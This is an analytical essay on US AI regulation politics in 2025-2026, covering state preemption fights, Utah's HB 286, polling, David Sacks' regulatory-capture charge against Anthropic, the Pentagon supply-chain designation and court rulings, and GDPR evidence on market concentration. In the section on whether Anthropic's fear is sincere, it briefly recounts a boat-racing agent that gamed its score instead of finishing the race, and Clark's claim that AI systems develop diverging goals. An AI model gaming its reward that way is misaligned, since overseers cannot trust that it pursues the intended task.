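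Both senators and governors talked most about children. Hawley said in December that states, mostly Republican ones, were the ones fighting deepfake pornography in schools and child traffickers online, and asked, "Why would we want to cut their legs out from under them?" Blackburn also cited laws from conservative states: a Tennessee law protecting musicians' voices, an Arkansas law against sexually explicit AI images of real people, and a North Dakota law against stalking with AI-powered robots and drones. None of these resembles the Colorado statute that Trump's order described, but the House moratorium was not limited to laws like that one. Hawley overstated his case when he said that no state regulation touching AI could have remained in force, because the House text spared general laws that treated AI like other technology. For the same reason, "amnesty" was too strong a word.

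Bannon's complaint was about power. He told Nguyen that he opposed "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people", not AI itself, and named Altman, Musk, Amodei and Sacks. He thus grouped Sacks, the president's adviser, with the chief executives whom Sacks and his allies accused of seeking regulatory capture. Davis said that "AI oligarchs" wanted to take every copyright, harm children for profit and cancel conservatives. Hawley alleged that Big Tech was spending heavily in Washington to remove every restriction on its conduct.

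Hawley applied the capture charge to the effort to block state laws. In Paris, Vance had told governments to ask who gains when a massive incumbent requests safety rules. Hawley asked who gains when incumbents request that states have no rules, as several of the largest had done. Stigler's theory covers Hawley's case, since an industry can want the government's help against regulators as much as against competitors.

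The populists' version of the capture charge also has a weakness, because blocking state laws helps every AI company, including start-ups. Andreessen may be right that small firms would gain more in proportion to their size. If Hawley is right, preemption would serve the industry at the public's expense, but it would not shut anyone out of the market. The industry was also divided. Quartz noted that both Anthropic and hardline conservatives opposed the first attempt at preemption.

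Religious objections to AI and fears about jobs widened the opposition, although neither has much to do with whether a state or Washington writes the rules. Joe Allen, who appears on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that building a machine greater than the human mind was among the "most blasphemous endeavors" possible. Others feared for children's mental health or for jobs. Senators and governors said less about jobs when they wrote about the moratorium, perhaps because few of the state laws at risk in 2025 dealt with layoffs.

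### The administration's answer

Sacks replied to DeSantis and other worried Republicans in a post on X on 8 December 2025, three days before Trump signed the order. He denied that he was proposing a moratorium, according to a summary by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative project that campaigns against online censorship. He argued that a company might develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks, and that the Constitution gives the federal government the power to regulate such commerce.

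He then gave assurances that states could still protect children and decide about local AI infrastructure such as data centres, and that copyright would remain a federal matter. On censorship, he argued that only a federal rule could keep AI unbiased, because conservative states' laws against political bias would have "limited effectiveness" while California had the most market power. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025) reported that he repeated the order's point about the burden on start-ups in a television interview that Friday.

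He conceded nothing with his assurance on creators, because copyright law was already federal. The assurance did not cover voices and likenesses, which Tennessee protects by state law and which Blackburn had fought over in June. The censorship argument depends on the federal government remaining friendly to conservatives. MRC noted that some state officials feared a future Democratic administration would use the federal standard against them.

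Child safety mattered most to the governors. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, thought the order did appear to tell federal agencies to leave state child-safety laws alone (Pfefferkorn (2025)). In an article carried by the National Education Policy Center, a critic accused Sacks of misleading Republican governors, because the order exempted child safety only from what he would propose to Congress. Events in Utah two months later showed whether officials would respect the broader assurance anyway.

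Davis used an almost identical list, the "four Cs" of children, conservatives, communities and creators. He said technology companies now conceded that any federal framework had to address them (South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*). By then the two sides were arguing less about whether Washington should ever override the states than about what it should offer in return.

### Utah, Texas and Pennsylvania

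Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, introduced House Bill 286 in Utah's 2026 session. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and reserved the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They would also have had to publish a child-protection plan for any chatbot that minors might use and that had a million monthly users. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent.

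On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo saying that officials were "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and regarded it as "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" (White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026)). Officials gave no reasons. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reported that they had also spoken to Fiefia several times and told him no changes would satisfy them.

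Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, answered that states should lead on such policy (KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026)). On 3 March more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure (Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026)), arguing that state laws were "fully consistent with conservative principles".

During the House debate, Fiefia described Adam, a teenager who he said had learned from a chatbot how to end his life. The majority leader then moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). Other accounts say the bill died in the Senate or that Fiefia withdrew it, but Utah Public Radio's is the most exact. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to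 doom it" (Axios, *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026).

A White House official later said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* that the administration had never told a state it could not enact child-safety protections, but did not address the memo. The denial may be literally true, since the memo opposed the bill but did not forbid it, and officials may have objected only to the duties on frontier developers. But they called the bill unfixable, although they could have asked Fiefia to remove those duties and keep the child-protection plan.

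Both of the administration's arguments are hard to apply to the Utah bill. A Republican wrote it, and nothing in it concerned race, sex or political bias. Its heaviest duties fell on incumbents, and start-ups training ordinary models had none. Fiefia's earlier work also counts against the idea that he was doing the incumbents a favour. In 2025 he sponsored a law requiring social media companies to let users take their data and their network of contacts to a rival service, which opens the market to newcomers. The remaining objection, that state laws create a patchwork, applies to any state law regardless of its merits.

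Other Republican state legislators kept working on AI laws. In Pennsylvania, Senator Tracy Pennycuick sponsored the SAFECHAT Act, which would require AI companies to include safeguards against chatbots encouraging self-harm or violence. She told NPR that she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing because it took too long. Senator Angela Paxton of Texas said that avoiding a patchwork of state laws was a good rule of thumb and that she would welcome strong federal legislation, but that states had to keep their powers until it existed. Florida's legislature, however, did not pass DeSantis's proposed AI "bill of rights."

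Fiefia's stand did not stop him from winning a Republican primary on 23 June, when he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. One local race is not enough evidence to tell how much AI affected the result.

### What Republican voters told pollsters

Poll results depend heavily on the alternative that pollsters offered. In November 2025 TechNet (2025), an industry group, had pollsters ask whether people preferred "a single national development policy" on AI or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". Of the 1,978 people who chose, 71 per cent preferred the national policy. The same month, YouGov conducted a poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposed preemption. It asked about using the defence bill to block states from regulating AI, and found 57 per cent against and 19 per cent in favour. The institute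 reported that Republicans and Democrats alike opposed the idea.

Both results can be true because TechNet's question described a national policy, while the defence-bill question described taking powers away. Many people, like Paxton, would rather have one good national rule but do not want to lose the state rules before they get it. When Trump voters were asked in the spring of 2026 who should set AI regulations, 59 per cent chose the federal government (Politico's *Poll* (2026)), which gives Sacks some support on who should regulate.

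Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 American adults whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI. Among the 519 Republicans, 53 per cent answered too little, 39 per cent about right and 7 per cent too much. Among Democrats, 77 per cent answered too little. A Vanderbilt University poll that NPR cites found Republicans slightly ahead of Democrats in favouring AI regulation, so the size of the gap between the parties is uncertain. Neither poll found that most Republicans shared the investors' wish for less regulation.

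Republican voters also supported a federal check on new models. Morning Consult surveyed 750 of them from 8 to 10 May 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), about three-quarters supported a plan to "test advanced AI systems for national security risks before they are publicly released", and about one in eight opposed it. The question encouraged support by presenting the plan as something Trump was considering and by coming straight after one about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI. The poll shows that Republican voters would have followed Trump towards more testing, but it is weaker evidence of what they would want if he opposed it.

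### From state powers to federal rules

Some of the same Republicans also proposed federal rules. Blackburn wrote the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which goes well beyond the White House's four-page framework of March 2026. Hawley joined Durbin, who had questioned Altman in 2023, on the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products, so people harmed by them could sue under product liability law (Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026)). Companies would not need permission to release a model.

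Bannon wanted stricter regulation, and in May 2026 he was among more than 60 Trump loyalists who urged the president in an open letter to test and approve powerful models before their release, Fortune (2026) reported. This comes close to the licence that Altman proposed in 2023, and it also leaves open how powerful a model would have to be to need approval. Bannon has no AI company to protect, but an approval process could still favour the firms best able to get through it.

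Data centres drew more attention than frontier models in the autumn campaign, and the industry had put large sums into political committees to influence the result. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas said he would "certainly support" local moratoriums on building them. Jon Husted of Ohio proposed a bill to make technology companies pay for the power their data centres need, and Trump said he would have signed it. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. Voters in both parties disliked data centres, so the poll does not show how much the issue hurt Republicans.

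In the week after the election, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to act before they lost their majority, and his plans included a national moratorium on data centres (Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026)). Matt Hasan, an economist whom Newsweek consulted, agreed that households should not pay for the industry's electricity but called a national halt "a blunt and economically costly response". Going by Yandle's list of warning signs, a ban on new data centres could also protect the incumbents Hawley distrusts, because existing ones would keep running and the largest technology companies own many of them.

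Before the vote, Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, had suggested that DeSantis or Hawley might challenge Vance for the 2028 presidential nomination on an anti-AI platform after a large Democratic victory. On the same panel, Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a technology policy group, complained that people now called even narrow preemption proposals "a gift to big tech" before discussing what the proposals would do.

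The next test of this will be the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers. It would also bar states from adding requirements on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, which made up most of Fiefia's bill, though states could still protect minors. Keith reported that Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and that he plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, but Obernolte had not signed on to it at the start of December.

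## Why did David Sacks accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture?

Vance and Trump had both spoken of regulation that favoured a few large companies, but neither had named a company seeking it. On 14 October 2025 Sacks, then the president's AI czar, named Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, according to Salon (2024), and its executives had become known for warning about the technology they sold.

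The quarrel was already months old. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* reported that officials had complained at a White House meeting about Anthropic's lobbying against the moratorium. They also resented that the company had hired former Biden officials, and one of its advisers had opposed the administration's deal to send American AI technology to Gulf states. In September Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and protects whistleblowers. No other major AI company publicly backed the bill before Governor Newsom signed it at the end of that month.

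### The exchange of October 2025

On 13 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at an AI conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. But people who look closely at AI, he wrote, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He expected the technology to go further than almost anyone thought, and he was "deeply afraid". Clark argued that developers grow these systems without fully understanding them, and that the systems develop goals that can diverge from what people want. He added that the systems had begun to write some of the code for the tools used to train their successors.

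Clark's policy proposals were modest by comparison. He wanted AI companies to listen to people's worries, and he wanted the public to make them disclose more about jobs, mental health, child safety and models that misbehave ("Force us to publish details on this"). He did not ask for licensing, a new agency or any limit on who may build AI.

Sacks replied on X the next day that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

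The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had supported the California bill only because Congress had not acted. He compared disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that openness now would help avoid the reactive regulation that he thought had held back nuclear power. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* (2025) reported that he also asked whether Sacks had published any plan for the federal regulation he said the country needed. The White House did not publish one until the following March.

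Krishnan, the White House adviser, soon joined in, accusing an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". After the Bloomberg column *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) took the company's side, Sacks denied targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He wrote that Anthropic had chosen to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration".

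Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, then called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He is a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, replied "Indeed".

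In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, published on 21 October, Amodei (2025) responded to what he called inaccurate claims, without mentioning Sacks. He listed Anthropic's ties to the government, including a $200 million Pentagon agreement, and its praise for the AI Action Plan. He wrote that Anthropic had opposed one proposal, the ten-year moratorium, because it would have blocked state action "without offering a federal alternative".

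Amodei began and ended the statement by agreeing with Vance. He quoted the vice president's recent remark that AI would probably both help and hurt, so people should maximise the good and minimise the bad, and wrote, "That perfectly captures our view." This was politically shrewd but didn't answer Sacks, because Vance's remark was about AI itself. In Paris, Vance had said much the same about who gains from safety rules as Sacks was saying now.

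### Is the fear sincere?

In these two sentences, Sacks claims that Anthropic stokes fear as a tactic, that it is the main cause of state AI bills, that those bills hurt start-ups, and that Anthropic gains from them.

His evidence for the first was Clark's talk. His strongest support comes near the end, where Clark said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and recommended telling far more people about the dangers. Someone who distrusts Anthropic can fairly read this as a plan to alarm the public and get laws passed. But Clark announced the plan in public, and anyone who believed in the danger would probably want to do the same.

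There is good evidence that he believes in it. In the talk he recalled a blog post that he and Amodei published in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle through the same targets, hitting walls and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. They took this as a small example of the safety problem more than four years before they had their own AI company to promote.

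Drawing on long experience of judging corporate claims, Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Even the commentator Liron Shapira, a harsh critic on the safety side, accepted that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but he complained that the company makes it acceptable for everybody else to build the technology by building it anyway.

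Anthropic could benefit commercially from its warnings even if they are sincere. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* noted that Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026 and that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days later. A warning that a product may change civilisation does suggest that the product is valuable. The timing proves little, though, because companies rarely arrange a deal of that size in 17 days. Investors also had a simpler reason to pay, since Amodei had reported the previous October that annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

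### Who was behind the state bills?

Sacks's weakest claim is that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation, and he gave no evidence for it. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* treats regulatory capture in AI as a real concern but finds little to support this claim.

Colorado's 2024 act dealt with discrimination, which Clark's talk does not discuss. Even in California, Anthropic mostly reacted to bills that other people had started. The non-profit group Encode helped draft SB 53, according to The Decoder. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the story from the supporters' side, recounts that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, that Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and that Anthropic came to support it after the drafters took its comments into account. Gizmodo counts Anthropic among the opponents.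 On either account, Anthropic was hesitant, and xAI supported regulation in California more firmly.

A weaker version of the claim is true. Anthropic's lobbying against the moratorium helped keep states free to regulate AI, and its endorsement of SB 53 let legislators cite a leading developer's support. But Republican governors, Blackburn and Bannon's audience also fought the moratorium, for their own reasons.

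OpenAI made a similar accusation about hidden sponsors in the same weeks, but the suspected sponsor was Musk. In its lawsuit with him, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, asking about the group's funders and any contact with Musk. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk did not fund the group and had nothing to do with SB 53. OpenAI described the subpoenas as a normal part of the case. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), safety groups said that Sacks and OpenAI were both trying to intimidate their critics.

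### Start-ups and what Anthropic gains

Sacks did not name any start-up that a state AI law had harmed. Amodei answered that SB 53 exempts all but the largest companies and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

He also wrote that hurting start-ups "makes no sense" because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. This does not answer the charge, which concerns firms that might train a competing model or give one away. A company can want start-ups as customers, such as one that builds a legal research tool on top of Claude, and still want few rivals. Sacks made the charge clearer in August 2026, when he repeated it as an outside adviser. Fortune (2026) reported his argument that Anthropic wants stringent rules that only it can easily meet, which would remove start-ups and open-source models as competitors.

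SB 53 could do little of that, because the firms it binds, such as OpenAI and Google, can easily afford to publish a safety plan. OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it", and Meta called it a step in the right direction.

Anthropic's own explanation for backing the bill points to a subtler advantage. *As Anthropic tries to maintain up with OpenAI*, a reprinted CNBC report, describes a blog post of 8 September 2025 in which the company warned that without such a law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure work. A company that already does this work gains when the law makes its rivals do it too. Economists would call that raising rivals' costs, but it is also how a minimum standard is supposed to work, since careful firms should not lose business to careless ones. Whether to call it capture depends on whether the standard is worth having,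 which Sacks did not discuss.

Chip export controls are a better example of a rule that would hold back Anthropic's competitors. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to Chinese data centres, and Chinese developers make many of the cheap open models that compete with Claude. He defends the policy on national security grounds, and the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley agree with him, so even if Anthropic's motive is commercial, the policy has supporters who back it on principle. Anthropic also stopped selling its services to companies under Chinese control, which cost it revenue.

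Anthropic has lobbied Washington on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards. It spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

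But if this was a strategy to win favourable rules, it was going badly. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) suggested that Anthropic's position might help it recruit researchers who care about safety but would win it nothing in Trump's Washington. The article also raised the question of hypocrisy on both sides, since Anthropic was spending billions on the technology it feared and Sacks himself came from technology investing.

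### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks soon widened the accusation. In November 2025 he wrote that Americans distrust AI because wealthy donors paid for a campaign to frighten them, and he called the network behind it the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations that study AI catastrophe or want strict rules to prevent it. She traced more than $1 billion to four donors: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed exchange FTX, whom a jury convicted of fraud. All four have links to effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to use evidence to do the most good. Some of its members think preventing human extinction should come first.

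*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money". Open Philanthropy, the Moskovitz organisation that Weiss-Blatt identified as by far the largest funder, replied that it supported nonpartisan work on real risks and believed in technological progress.

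Much of this is documented. The donors exist and spend heavily, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes how hundreds of millions of dollars funded a pipeline of people into AI laboratories, think tanks and the federal government. The donors also have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first funding round, supplying $25 million of the $124 million raised, and Moskovitz was another early investor.

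The theory does not explain public opinion. A comparison of two countries cannot isolate the effect of one group of donors. For most of the past decade, the donors spent their money on persuading elite institutions, and the effort to reach ordinary people through YouTube and TikTok is recent. The Seismic Foundation, which works on AI safety and would have preferred a different result, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below losing jobs and the effect on human relationships. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, similarly told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and unemployment, which are not the issues the billionaires focus on.

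Calling the network a single machine also hides disagreements inside it. Some of its members want to ban the most advanced AI, while others pay for technical research at the companies that build it. The $1 billion covers both groups, so a large part of it was never spent on publicity.

The financial ties could instead lead safety groups to favor weaker rules, which would be a more serious form of capture than the one Sacks alleges. In September 2026 TNW described how much AI safety philanthropy depends on money from a handful of AI companies. A donor whose fortune includes AI shares has a reason to avoid rules that would seriously hurt those companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and now a critic of the company, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he worried that many are "too cozy" with them.

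### The Biden officials and "woke AI"

Sacks's first post was entirely about money and competition. Within a week he added an ideological accusation, writing that the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* connects this accusation to the moratorium and SB 53. Sacks's phrase describes Colorado's old law better than SB 53.

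Amodei treated Sacks's sentence as an accusation against Claude. He cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than those of most other major developers. That finding rebuts the claim that Claude is unusually left-wing, but it doesn't address Sacks's sentence, which was about laws.

He had better evidence about the company's political connections. Amodei had publicly supported Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, in the 2024 election and had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". Three people who had worked on AI policy for Biden also joined Anthropic or advised it:

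- Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined in March 2025 to run a programme on beneficial uses of AI.
- Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on Biden's National Security Council, became head of national security. He held that post when he gave his statement to a Senate subcommittee, Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*.
- Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, became an outside adviser to the company, according to The Daily Beast.

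Sacks accused Anthropic of using former Biden officials to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The hope of a later job is a well-known route to regulatory capture, and a critic could reasonably ask whether it influenced these officials. But nobody has shown that Biden's officials wrote a rule to suit Anthropic, and they could no longer write rules by the time the company hired them. Amodei replied that Anthropic hired from both parties and had senior former Trump officials on its advisory council. In June 2025, after months of searching, the company was close to choosing a Republican for its top government relations job, according to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*.

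### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's most damaging dispute was over a contract. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, and its terms prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its surveillance rules had already annoyed officials in 2025, when the company turned down requests from contractors working with the FBI and the Secret Service.

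The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful use" of Claude. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to agree, and Amodei refused. Brookings notes that Hegseth then called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and signed a contract with OpenAI.

The government had a serious argument that a commander cannot easily depend on a supplier that decides which lawful missions its product will perform, and that elected officials, not a company's executives, answer to voters for how the country fights. Trump made the argument in ideological terms in his post of 27 February, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that was trying to dictate how the military fights wars. Two days later Sacks reposted Andreessen's old claim that Biden's officials had planned to centralise AI, and wrote that those officials had gone to work for Anthropic "as soon as the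 admin was over". MRC Free Speech America (2026) put the post's views at nearly 60 million.

The dispute had nothing to do with regulatory capture, since Anthropic was not asking for a law that bound its competitors and it lost a large customer by refusing. The label "woke" was not much more accurate, because the disputed terms did not concern race or sex. Many conservatives object to government surveillance of Americans, and Sacks himself had warned in July 2025 against "Orwellian" uses of AI.

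On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Hegseth also designated the company a risk under a second law, which covers defence procurement. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

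While the cases went on, the White House began moving back towards Anthropic. By May it was doing so because the company's best models were "too powerful to ignore", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* also says that a new frontier model made officials reconsider their belief that fears about AI were overblown (its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic). But in June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its most advanced models for several weeks.

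### Two laws, two rulings

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco set aside the designation under the procurement law. That law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that the definition does not cover a company openly enforcing its contract terms. She also found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

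The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the two judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the act does not reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

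The majority's definition is broad enough that the Pentagon could in principle apply the same reasoning to any major developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to show that the refusals threatened its work.

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic wanted regulation for its own benefit, and the only improper motive either court found was the government's. The rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. After the September decision, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies could still use it. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

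## Do AI safety rules favour large companies?

Sacks's accusation against Anthropic rested on a claim that Vance had made in Paris, that safety rules cost small developers more than large ones. This is true of some rules, but whether it is true of a particular AI law depends on whom the law covers and what it requires of them. The laws that officials attacked in 2025 and 2026 differ greatly in both respects.

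### How a flat cost hurts small firms

Suppose a state requires every AI developer to write a safety plan, hire an auditor and file reports, which costs each developer $2 million a year regardless of size. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $20 million would spend 10 per cent. The rule would give the large company an advantage over the small one even if the large company never wanted the rule.

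If legislators exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing and the large one still pays $2 million, so the rule slightly favours the small company.

A successful start-up eventually outgrows the exemption. In the example, a company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on duties that cost $2 million, or 0.4 per cent of its revenue, which is unlikely to stop it from growing. The threshold would matter more if the duties cost much more, or if legislators later lowered it.

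Large developers can also use contracts to pass their duties on to companies that use their models. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model may have to accept limits on what it does, or checks on its own users, because the model's developer has promised regulators that it will control the risks. These terms apply even if the law exempts the start-up.

Restrictions on open models are a separate problem that has little to do with revenue. A rule requiring developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model would prevent them from letting people download it, because nobody can recall the copies. Start-ups and academics who rely on free models would then have to buy access from companies that keep their models closed.

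### What happened under Europe's privacy law

In Paris, Vance cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as evidence of the burden on smaller firms. The regulation, which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits how organisations collect, use and share the personal data of EU residents. It applies to firms of any size, anywhere in the world, that handle this data. The maximum fine is 4 per cent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger, so a fine could in theory exceed a small firm's annual revenue.

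Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement, hosting and similar services. They chose more than 27,000 sites from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited the sites, using software to appear as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers the browser contacted.

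A week after the law took effect, the number of links between sites and suppliers had fallen by 15 per cent, with three-quarters of that drop coming within two days of the deadline. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers. Concentration, a measure of how far a few firms dominate a market, rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. This is close to what the capture charge predicts, but it could happen without either company capturing regulators.

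By the end of 2018 both totals had returned to their earlier levels. A difference persisted only in advertising, which had 6 per cent fewer links and 6.3 per cent more concentration than before the law. It is hard to tell how reassuring the rebound is. Sites had been adding suppliers for more than a decade, so a return to the old level may hide growth that the law prevented, and the economists had no clean comparison group to test this. Sites may also have stopped worrying about fines, since regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020.

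The large suppliers also gained for a slightly different reason than in the invented example. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that the sites, not their users, chose the large suppliers. Johnson and his co-authors think sites may have preferred them because their products were better or because they seemed legally safer. An exemption for small suppliers would not fully solve that problem, because their customers would still fear a fine.

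In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store, checking each quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019 which were still available. About 100,000 apps had been leaving each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Around a third of all apps disappeared in the surrounding months. Those apps had only about 3.3 per cent of the market, so most users probably didn't notice.

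The fall in new apps was more serious, at 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations also fell, by 40 per cent, which suggests that developers could not reliably tell beforehand which apps would succeed, since higher costs would then have discouraged mostly the failures. From this the economists estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

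Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) concluded that most of the decline the economists had measured came from Google removing outdated apps, not from the law. In 2018 Google removed such apps on a large scale for the first time in ten years, and the number of apps in its store began to fall in late March, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store shrank by only about a tenth.

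This is a strong objection to the figure of a third but a weaker one to the fall in new apps, because the economists found that new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up could have had no effect. Like Johnson and his co-authors, they had no comparison group unaffected by the law. Over the following year 42.1 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7 and 50 per cent of those from developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, so either the law had effects worldwide or something else was removing apps everywhere.

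I would put most weight on the entry result and the short-run shift towards Google and Facebook.

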